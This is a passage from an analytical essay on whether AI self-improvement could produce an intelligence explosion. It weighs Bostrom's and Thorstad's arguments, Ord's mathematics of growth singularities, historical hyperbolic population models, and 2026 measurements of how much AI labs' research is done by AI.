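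| 16 times | 16.4 | 1.5 |

Bostrom gives the same 7.5 months for the first doubling and the same asymptote. He also says that capacity has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but the equation gives only about 260-fold by then and reaches a thousandfold at 17.97 months, about two days later. When I is much larger than c, the growth rate is close to I squared. Ord explains that any power above 1 produces a curve with a vertical asymptote at a finite time. Bostrom notes that real growth would leave the curve when it approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

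The result depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance. With the same starting point and the same feedback, the thousandfold gain takes about thirteen years if recalcitrance stays constant after the crossover, and more than two thousand years if it rises in proportion to capacity. Bostrom offers his trajectories as illustrations and says that many others are possible, so his argument depends on whether he has good reason to expect low or falling recalcitrance near the human level.

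Bostrom gives several reasons why a machine might pass quickly from below human level to far above it. The field might be held up by a single missing insight, whose discovery would produce the whole jump. A general reasoning system might improve unnoticed while specialised methods still beat it, then suddenly overtake them. Engineers might quickly clean up the first emulated brain. A project could buy more computers once its software worked. A system that suddenly became able to read with understanding might absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people overrate the distance between a dull person and Einstein because their own intelligence falls within that range. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the two would be close together, and a machine that took years to reach the dull person's level might pass Einstein's within another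 month. Jebari and Lundborg draw the opposite conclusion from techne, which varies more between people than intelligence does. If the human range is wide in the ability that matters, a machine will take longer to cross it.

Thorstad thinks that the first two of Bostrom's reasons merely restate the hope of an explosion, and that the others describe plausible improvements without showing that they would be large or would last. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, another instalment of the online reading guide to the book, similarly objects that the unread library and the spare computers each provide a one-time gain, and that both had probably been used up already. Large language models support this objection about the library, because their developers train them on huge quantities of text from the start, leaving no internet for them to discover on reaching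 human level. Bostrom's remaining case rests mostly on the growth of optimisation power, which has to outpace whatever makes progress harder.

### How much evidence does the claim need?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and directs his five objections at the growth that comes afterwards. He first argues that sustained exponential or faster growth, until machines exceed people as people exceed mice, is an extraordinary claim with a low initial probability, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Bostrom concedes that a transition of this size over a few years or less has no precedent outside "myth and religion".

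Rapid growth has misled forecasters before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about eight billion. The model fitted past growth well, but its prediction failed because the same process did not continue.

The best reply is that the burden of proof depends on the claim. Thorstad is arguing against growth over several orders of magnitude, and he is right to demand strong support for that. An intelligence explosion that compressed ten years of progress into one would be a smaller claim. Once machines can do research, forecasting an unchanged pace of progress also needs an argument, because it implies that an enormous increase in research labour will make hardly any difference. Thorstad himself reports that, on leading theories of economic growth,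 rapid technological progress driven by AI leads to runaway growth.

The wording of Thorstad's own conclusion moved slightly in this direction. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. "Undersupported" suits this objection better, because a high burden of proof determines how much evidence to demand and is not itself evidence of slow growth.

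### Do good ideas become harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. Economists find that discoveries get harder to make in the same way in many fields. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

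Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, which people sometimes cite as evidence for explosive growth. He draws on a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 while the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. The industry kept up the pace only by adding researchers and money. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. Machines might handle a large stock of existing knowledge better than people do, but that would help with only one cause of the decline.

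This shows that a fixed research effort will slow down. In a self-improvement loop, though, the effort is not fixed. Suppose that the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, that each doubling also doubles the amount of research the machines do per year, and that each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Ideas are then getting harder to find at every step. Yet the second doubling takes nine months, the third under seven, and the whole series fits into four years. If each doubling needed 2.5 times as much research, the second would take fifteen months and the third almost nineteen, and the loop would slow down. The outcome depends on which grows faster, the difficulty or the research effort. (The number r, the returns to research effort, measures this balance for AI software, and a fully automated loop speeds up when r is above 1.)

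The semiconductor figures look quite different on this test. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, in line with Moore's law. If the research needed per doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, it rose by only about 14% from each doubling to the next. A loop in which each doubling of chip capacity also doubled the supply of research would have accelerated sharply. No such loop existed, because the extra researchers came from universities, not the chips. The history therefore doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen, though it is weak evidence against one.

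The same figures matter for Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's 18-month example. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had produced the historical doublings, and inferred that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, and concludes that hardware gains have been getting more recalcitrant. He is right about the effort, and right that each doubling took more of it. But both he and Bostrom define recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit*, and on that definition it fell steeply. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the effort rose eighteen-fold, so by 2014 each additional transistor took less than a hundred-thousandth of the effort it took in 1971. If we put the corrected history into Bostrom's equation and keep his rate of progress at the crossover, recalcitrance falls roughly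 as 1/I^0.8 and the asymptote moves from 18 months to about 23.

Thorstad's other, much stronger criticism of the example is that Bostrom treats a doubling of hardware capacity as a doubling of intelligence, which nothing in the history of chips supports.

The objection that ideas get harder to find cannot by itself rule out acceleration, but it has more force over a long run. The difficulty need not keep rising at 14%, or at any constant rate, so a loop that speeds up for five doublings may slow down over the next twenty.

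### Bottlenecks

A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become only ten times as fast. Self-improving AI would depend on many such parts. Building better hardware involves mining, factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may also reach a limit, if researchers are already close to the best possible algorithms.

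The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove all that Thorstad claims. He says at one point that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in his summary that it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His example supports only the first claim. A research programme running at ten times its former speed would make a decade of progress in a year, which most people would call an explosion. If only a hundredth of the work could not be sped up, the limit would be a hundredfold. People also try to ease bottlenecks. When experiments are scarce, researchers choose them more carefully, and when a factory holds up everything else, people try to replace it first.

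*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, most of them worthless. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. Tests take the same time for every agent, so one with an intelligence of 90% could be at most nine times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10%. In the simulations, the speed advantage reached a factor of 8.9. When each test took a hundred times as long, as a physical experiment might compared with a digital one, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, against 9.4 in the digital scenario.

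Luuk's simulation makes the bottleneck argument precise but doesn't test it, because it assumes that intelligence cannot shorten an experiment. Real scientists sometimes find a quicker experiment or replace one with a calculation. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. Much of AI research is digital, although large training runs still take time and computers, so the objection is weaker against a software intelligence explosion than against one that needs new chips at every step. In either case, the bottleneck limits how fast the self-improvement loop can run, but some acceleration would remain unless the slow parts made up most of the work from the beginning.

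### Physical limits

Growth in nature stops when it runs out of resources or is limited by the laws of physics. Thorstad again uses Moore's law as an example. Packing more transistors into the same area has increased the energy passing through it, and with current technology too much energy overheats the circuit. New factories cost billions of dollars. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times the width of an atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects interfere. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

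Chalmers agrees that these obstacles exist and that most feedback loops in nature eventually peter out, but he replies that nothing suggests human thought is close to the best that physics permits. A brain runs on about twenty watts, and he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Even if transistors stopped shrinking, better algorithms could still make good use of existing chips.

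Of the five objections, this one is the weakest against an initial acceleration, because a ceiling has no effect on growth far below it. It does rule out any forecast that follows Bostrom's curve all the way to month 18, though Bostrom never made such a forecast. Whether it rules out less extreme forecasts depends on how many orders of magnitude separate human intelligence from the limit. That number is unknown, and neither Thorstad nor Chalmers has a way to measure it.

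### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had grown only linearly. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad doubts anyone would want to claim. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

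Much of this debate depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one. A program that gained 400 points every decade would show linear growth on that scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent would multiply by ten each decade, which is exponential growth. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, such as a logarithm, for which it fails, so neither side can settle the debate by choosing a scale.

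The feedback loop depends on how much more research a system does when its capacity doubles. Research output could grow by much less than double and the loop could still accelerate. The semiconductor figure, with each doubling needing 14% more research than the last, can illustrate this. If research output rose only as the cube root of capacity, each doubling would raise it by 26%, and the doublings would keep getting faster. If it instead rose as the logarithm of capacity, each doubling would add the same fixed amount. Starting from one unit of research and adding one with each doubling, the doublings would get faster through the eighth, by which time capacity would have grown 256-fold, and slower after that.

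This objection could rule out a sustained explosion and, if the link between capacity and research is weak enough, any acceleration at all. It is the most serious of the five objections because it does not depend on a distant limit. But it rests on an empirical premise that has since been challenged. Thorstad wrote that no plausible measure of performance showed consistent exponential growth, and he invited his opponents to supply one.

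One candidate measure of AI capability is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, a forecasting group, put the horizon's current doubling time at 4 months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. His colleague Eli Lifland put it at 4.5 months. They had earlier estimated 5.5 months, but shortened this partly because newly tested models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

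This contradicts the claim that performance improves linearly at best on almost any measure, but it doesn't establish proportionality. A person who can finish an eight-hour task is not eight times as intelligent as one who can finish only a one-hour task, and developers' spending on computing power and research also grew exponentially over the same period. Thorstad could also reply, as he did about world population, that a few years of rapid growth is weak evidence about the next several orders of magnitude. Researchers can similarly test his premise about the limits of algorithms by measuring how much extra work each new doubling of software efficiency takes.

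## Does explosive growth require a mathematical singularity?

An intelligence explosion does not require a mathematical singularity, because growth can be fast enough to transform the world without ever becoming infinite. According to Thorstad, the most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic growth, which does have a singularity. It becomes infinite at a definite date, as Bostrom's curve does at 18 months, although nothing real can.

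### One equation and its exponent

Let A be some measure of AI capability. If better AI helps to produce better AI, the rate at which A grows depends on A itself, and a simple way to write this is

dA/dt = kA^p,

where k is a constant and p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^p. At p = 0 there is no feedback, and A grows by the same amount every year. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than that but slower than exponential. At p = 1 progress is proportional to A, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

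To find when a curve with p above 1 reaches infinity, divide both sides by A^p and integrate from the starting level A₀. The result is

1/A₀^(p−1) − 1/A^(p−1) = (p−1)kt.

As A grows, the second term on the left shrinks towards zero, so A passes every finite level before the time

t* = 1 / ((p−1) k A₀^(p−1)).

In the table, every curve starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year.

| p | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to reach infinity |
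|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 999 years | never |
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 61 years | never |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 6.0 months | 1 year (less nine hours) | 1 year |

The first doublings in the rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by about a week, which is far too little to detect with existing rough measures of AI capability. Yet only the curve for 1.1 has a mathematical singularity, and even that curve reaches 1,000 times its starting value five years before it becomes infinite.

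Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity in hyperbolic growth models to occur. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares these models with exponential ones, which often describe the start of a process well and then fail as the process nears a limit. A hyperbola could fit AI progress for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

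### From research effort to the exponent

The equation leaves open what p would be for real AI research. Economists have a standard model of how research produces ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, for example, twice as many people working at once make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

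Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of chips, so that the number of digital researchers is proportional to C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With the stock of chips fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Ord notes that A measures efficiency here, so strictly this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

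The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent p, while other writers use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. With r in the second sense, p − 1 = β(r − 1), so p and r both have their threshold at 1. But the same r can go with different speeds. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is still 2 but p is only 1.2, and from the same initial growth rate the curve takes two and a half times as long to reach infinity.

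A value of r below 1 does not mean that progress is slow. The research organisation Forethought works through both cases in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starting with a first doubling that takes one month. If r is 3, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the series piles up towards an infinite date. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, so progress is fizzling out, but software still becomes about thirty times as efficient in a little under a year. (The measured values of r are a matter for the evidence on current AI development.)

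This model uses chips only to run researchers, but real AI research also needs them for experiments. An EA Forum analysis of how well compute and labour substitute for each other explains that if extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a fixed stock of chips caps effective research effort. The term (CA)^λ then stops growing, p falls to 1 − β, and the acceleration ends however many digital researchers there are.

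### Faster than exponential, with no infinite date

In the simple equation, any growth faster than exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of writing the feedback as a power of A. For any rule dA/dt = f(A) with f always positive, each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. There is a mathematical singularity exactly when this integral is finite.

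His main example is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate, log A, keeps rising, but the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite at any finite time. Successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. Starting from 2, A is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and over a million after three.

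This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another. Ord admits that the range of such rules is narrow and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find. He also discovered that Kurzweil, who made the term "the singularity" famous, had preferred the same equation and so did not expect a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil reasoned that a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

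### The time that one turn of the loop takes

Ord's more important argument is that feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from thirty metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps. An AI system that designs its successor also improves in steps, each of which may last months or years, because people or AI systems must run experiments and train the new model before it can contribute.

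If A_n is the capability after n turns of the loop, the stepwise rule is

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

Suppose f(A) is A², which gives hyperbolic growth in the smooth equation. Starting from 1, a stepwise process that adds f(A) each turn reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The smooth curve from the same start reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the stepwise process has completed one turn and reached 2. A finite number of turns can add only a finite amount, however fast f grows.

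An infinite date therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, which is possible only if the turns keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time. If T_n is the generation time of the nth turn and ΔA_n the gain it brings, his theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

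Both conditions are necessary. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns fit in before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never passes that total. When the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, all the turns are over by a finite date and A has passed every level by then.

Ord illustrates this with two strange processes. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one generation, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth, at time 2.08, it has 620 digits. This process has no singularity, because the generation times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, so after a billion generations A has gained about 21. This process has a singularity, at about time 100, yet it would be safer to live alongside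 than the first.

The theorem treats improvement as a sequence of separate generations, whereas real laboratories run many overlapping projects. Ord replies that if progress is smooth but depends on what AI could do a fixed time earlier, the delay also rules out a mathematical singularity.

### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an example of shrinking generation times. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI takes over the research that sustains this growth. After one doubling, the AI runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months, at which point speed would become infinite.

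Something would stop this, even if only the time it takes to build chip factories. Suppose, then, that each doubling takes at least some minimum time. The table gives the month in which speed reaches each level.

| Speed compared with the start | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of six months | Always 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 46.5 | 46.5 | 54 | 120 |
| 1,024 times | 48.0 | 51.5 | 84 | 240 |
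| About a million times | 48.0 | 61.5 | 144 | 480 |
| Infinity | 48 | never | never | never |

If the doubling time cannot fall below one month, the curve is identical to Solomonoff's until month 46.5. After that, speed doubles every month, and there is no mathematical singularity. But speed still reaches 1,024 times its original level in month 51.5, only three and a half months later than on the singular curve. The last five months bring progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace. This curve would therefore leave people unprepared if the singular one would.

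A minimum generation time of six months makes much more difference, because the same 1,024-fold gain then takes seven years. For safety, the length of this minimum matters more than whether the generation time can reach zero.

Ord expects each round of improvement to have a minimum length, which depends on what is being improved. Designing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades. Developing better methods for training a large model from scratch takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding, the program that feeds it tasks and tools, in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out soon unless the model itself also changed. Forethought sees more room for training to speed up. If researchers made training thirty times as efficient, they could use part of the gain to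 cut a run to a third of its length and the rest to train a model ten times as large. Repeating this would bring training times down towards zero. Ord replies that they would hit a limit somewhere. He is very probably right, but two or three such cuts would shorten a six-month run to weeks, which may be fast enough to be dangerous.

Ord warns against taking comfort from his theorem, since even a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Readers of the economic models would take this for the beginning of a hyperbola. If the pattern continued, the measure would not reach infinity at any finite date, but it would still grow about 300-fold in the first year. His own forecast is milder than these examples. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement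 probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

### Four phases and several ceilings

If generation time has a minimum and capability has a maximum, growth follows a course that Ord finds plausible. He divides it into four phases, numbered 0 to 3.

0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more and more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
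2. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In Solomonoff's example with a one-month floor on doubling time, phase 1 lasts 46.5 months, and then phase 2 begins. A critic could correctly point out in month 47 that the acceleration had stopped, but capability would be doubling every month.

Phase 3 could come at very different levels of intelligence. The highest possible level would be the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things and could not predict every chaotic system. AI might level off long before that, at the limit of what can be achieved with the energy of one star, with silicon chips, or with neural networks. It might lack training data about things that people do not put into words, or the first self-improving system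 might have a defect that it could not overcome. Ord criticises the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion would end only near omniscience. An explosion that ended much lower could still leave people far behind, and two explosions need not end at the same level.

These possibilities also limit what early data can show. A curve's whole course determines whether it has an asymptote, so no measurement over a finite period can settle the question. If progress has sped up with each of the last five gains in capability, that is some evidence that it will speed up with the next, but a floor or a ceiling may be just ahead. Ord therefore wants generation times themselves to be measured.

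### Infinite on which measure?

The shape of a growth curve can also depend on the scale, such as whether chess skill is measured in Elo points or odds of winning. Ord finds that this matters less for singularities than for other kinds of growth. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. Switching between the two scales can therefore change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity in finite time.

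Not every pair of measures is related in this way. Suppose that a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred and then to zero. Its mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering, goes from ten tasks to a hundred and then to infinity, while its reliability goes from 90% to 99% and then to 100%. The first measure has a mathematical singularity, even though reaching 100% reliability is an unremarkable event. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity. Early descriptions of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

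METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long they were. But it might still be unable to learn continually from experience or have an original idea. A system could also transform research while its time horizon remained finite. Time horizons are therefore useful for tracking progress on the tasks they cover, but not for determining whether AI as a whole is heading for a singularity.

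There is a similar gap between efficiency and superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. With unlimited computing power, a system trained this way might become superb at mathematics and programming but stay mediocre where a computer can't check the answers. A could then follow the growth equations exactly, all the way to infinity, without producing superintelligence.

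### Doomsday and the long run

The 1960 model that implied an infinite world population in 2026 is the best-known case of a singularity found in real data. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding slows growth. They proposed that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population becomes better at keeping itself alive. Their best fit was

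N = 179 billion / T^0.99,

where T is the number of years left until late 2026. In terms of the growth equation, p is about 2. The typical error was only 7%, and the date had a margin of five and a half years either way. They announced that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

They were partly joking. Friday 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never expected the disaster to happen. The original paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, which would have had to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. Nobody built one, but the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

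The formula implied that the population growth rate would double from 1.5% a year in 1960 to about 3% in 1993. The rate actually peaked in the early 1960s, as the biologist Joel Cohen notes in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Yet the population did not fall behind the formula until about 1993, and in the 1970s and 1980s the formula's forecasts were better than those of many demographers. For about thirty years, then, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the singularity was on schedule. By the middle of 2023, the formula gave 54 billion people, but there were 8 billion.

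Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with modern data. He plotted 1/N against time, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that reaches zero on the date when N becomes infinite. He found such a line, with p equal to 2, only from about 1700 to 2000, and it reached zero in 2030. The data before 1700 fitted a much slower curve that reached zero in 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, she would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because the industrial revolution had not happened yet. He now predicts that population will peak at about 8.2 billion in 2030, but this is also an extrapolation, and a doubtful one. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, as Origo's *Két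 hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a firmer explanation of hyperbolic growth in 1993. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. The loop broke when better living conditions stopped leading to more births. AI might restore this link, since a company that can afford more chips can run more digital researchers even if births don't rise. The loop could break again for other reasons, for example if governments restricted what those researchers could do.

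World output shows a similar pattern. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output followed a 1/T² curve from the year 1 to 1973, which corresponds to a p of 1.5. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model that allows for random shocks to estimates of output over twelve thousand years. Its central projection became infinite around 2047. He did not take the date literally, and growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

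These fits show that p can stay above 1 for centuries in a real process with feedback, but they are poor evidence about whether or when it will do so again. The economist William Nordhaus tried a more direct method in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computing were about to make the economy explode, there should be early signs, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Some indicators were moving in the direction that would suggest a singularity, but most were not, and he concluded that one was not near. His data predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. They also describe the whole economy, and AI research is such a small part of it that the research could accelerate a good deal before his indicators moved.

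## Is AI development now showing the feedback loop?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the signs should appear inside the few companies that build the most capable models long before they appear in national statistics. In 2026, those companies, and evaluators given access by one of them, published many measurements relevant to how much AI research AI now does, whether this has made progress faster, and whether faster progress is leading to further acceleration.

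AI could write all of a laboratory's code and barely speed up progress if researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. A good coding tool could also double the pace of progress once without making it keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI systems are enough to keep capabilities accelerating without growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. They avoid giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has started because, as two of them explained in a note for METR (2026), some people use the term for any feedback at all, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth.

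### How much of the research does AI do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and rated how much of the work Claude did each month. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" when it takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share of work that Claude led rose every month, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. By August AI was collaborating or leading in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

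Claude itself made the ratings, which is a weakness. When Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff, the two matched exactly 59% of the time and to within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. So Claude was at least as reliable a judge as a colleague, but the low agreement between staff shows that the scale is imprecise. Such disagreements probably can't explain the rise from 1% to 26%, but they might explain the last step, from 22% to 26%.

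Which work people still do also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Epoch AI uses a finer breakdown of 62 tasks and rates AI's role in each, though it calls the ratings best guesses. It rates AI as already leading in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. AI only helps people think when a laboratory chooses what to work on, allocates computing power or decides what to release. If those decisions matter most, Claude could lead a quarter of the work but account for much less than a quarter of the progress.

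*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gathers similar reports from several companies. Its 22 authors include three Turing Award winners (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto) and Greaves, the philosopher whose definition of existential catastrophe appears above. They also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know the work at first hand and have an interest in how the public sees it. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

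OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to GovAI's page for *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research and development tasks that would take staff days. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own systems. A chart from the report, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part, from late July, began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows how heavily researchers use AI, but not how much research they get for the money.

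Tests by outsiders have shown weaker results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated, very roughly, that a further 1% speedup took a person 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already heavily optimised and let them spend up to $10,000, which would buy a speedup of about 4% at the human rate. The Decoder reports that the AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

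Newer models have not closed the gap in ordinary research work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them have the highest scores on its capabilities index. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

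*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reconciles these results by comparing an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. So far, the robot has picked the low-hanging ones. It might fill a quarter of the baskets without ever reaching the top of the tree.

### Has progress become faster?

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which followed an expert workshop in July 2025, notes that some people see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If they are right, the pace of progress should not have changed much.

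AI progress has sped up, but the first acceleration came too early to be evidence of a feedback loop. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, on an arbitrary scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Nine months after the acceleration began, AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and to the growing use of reinforcement learning. People invented those methods, and new methods can speed up AI progress even if AI doesn't help to invent the next ones.

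The acceleration was not general, either. Epoch AI found it on three of the four measures it examined. Those three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best over the whole period, though Epoch warns that it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

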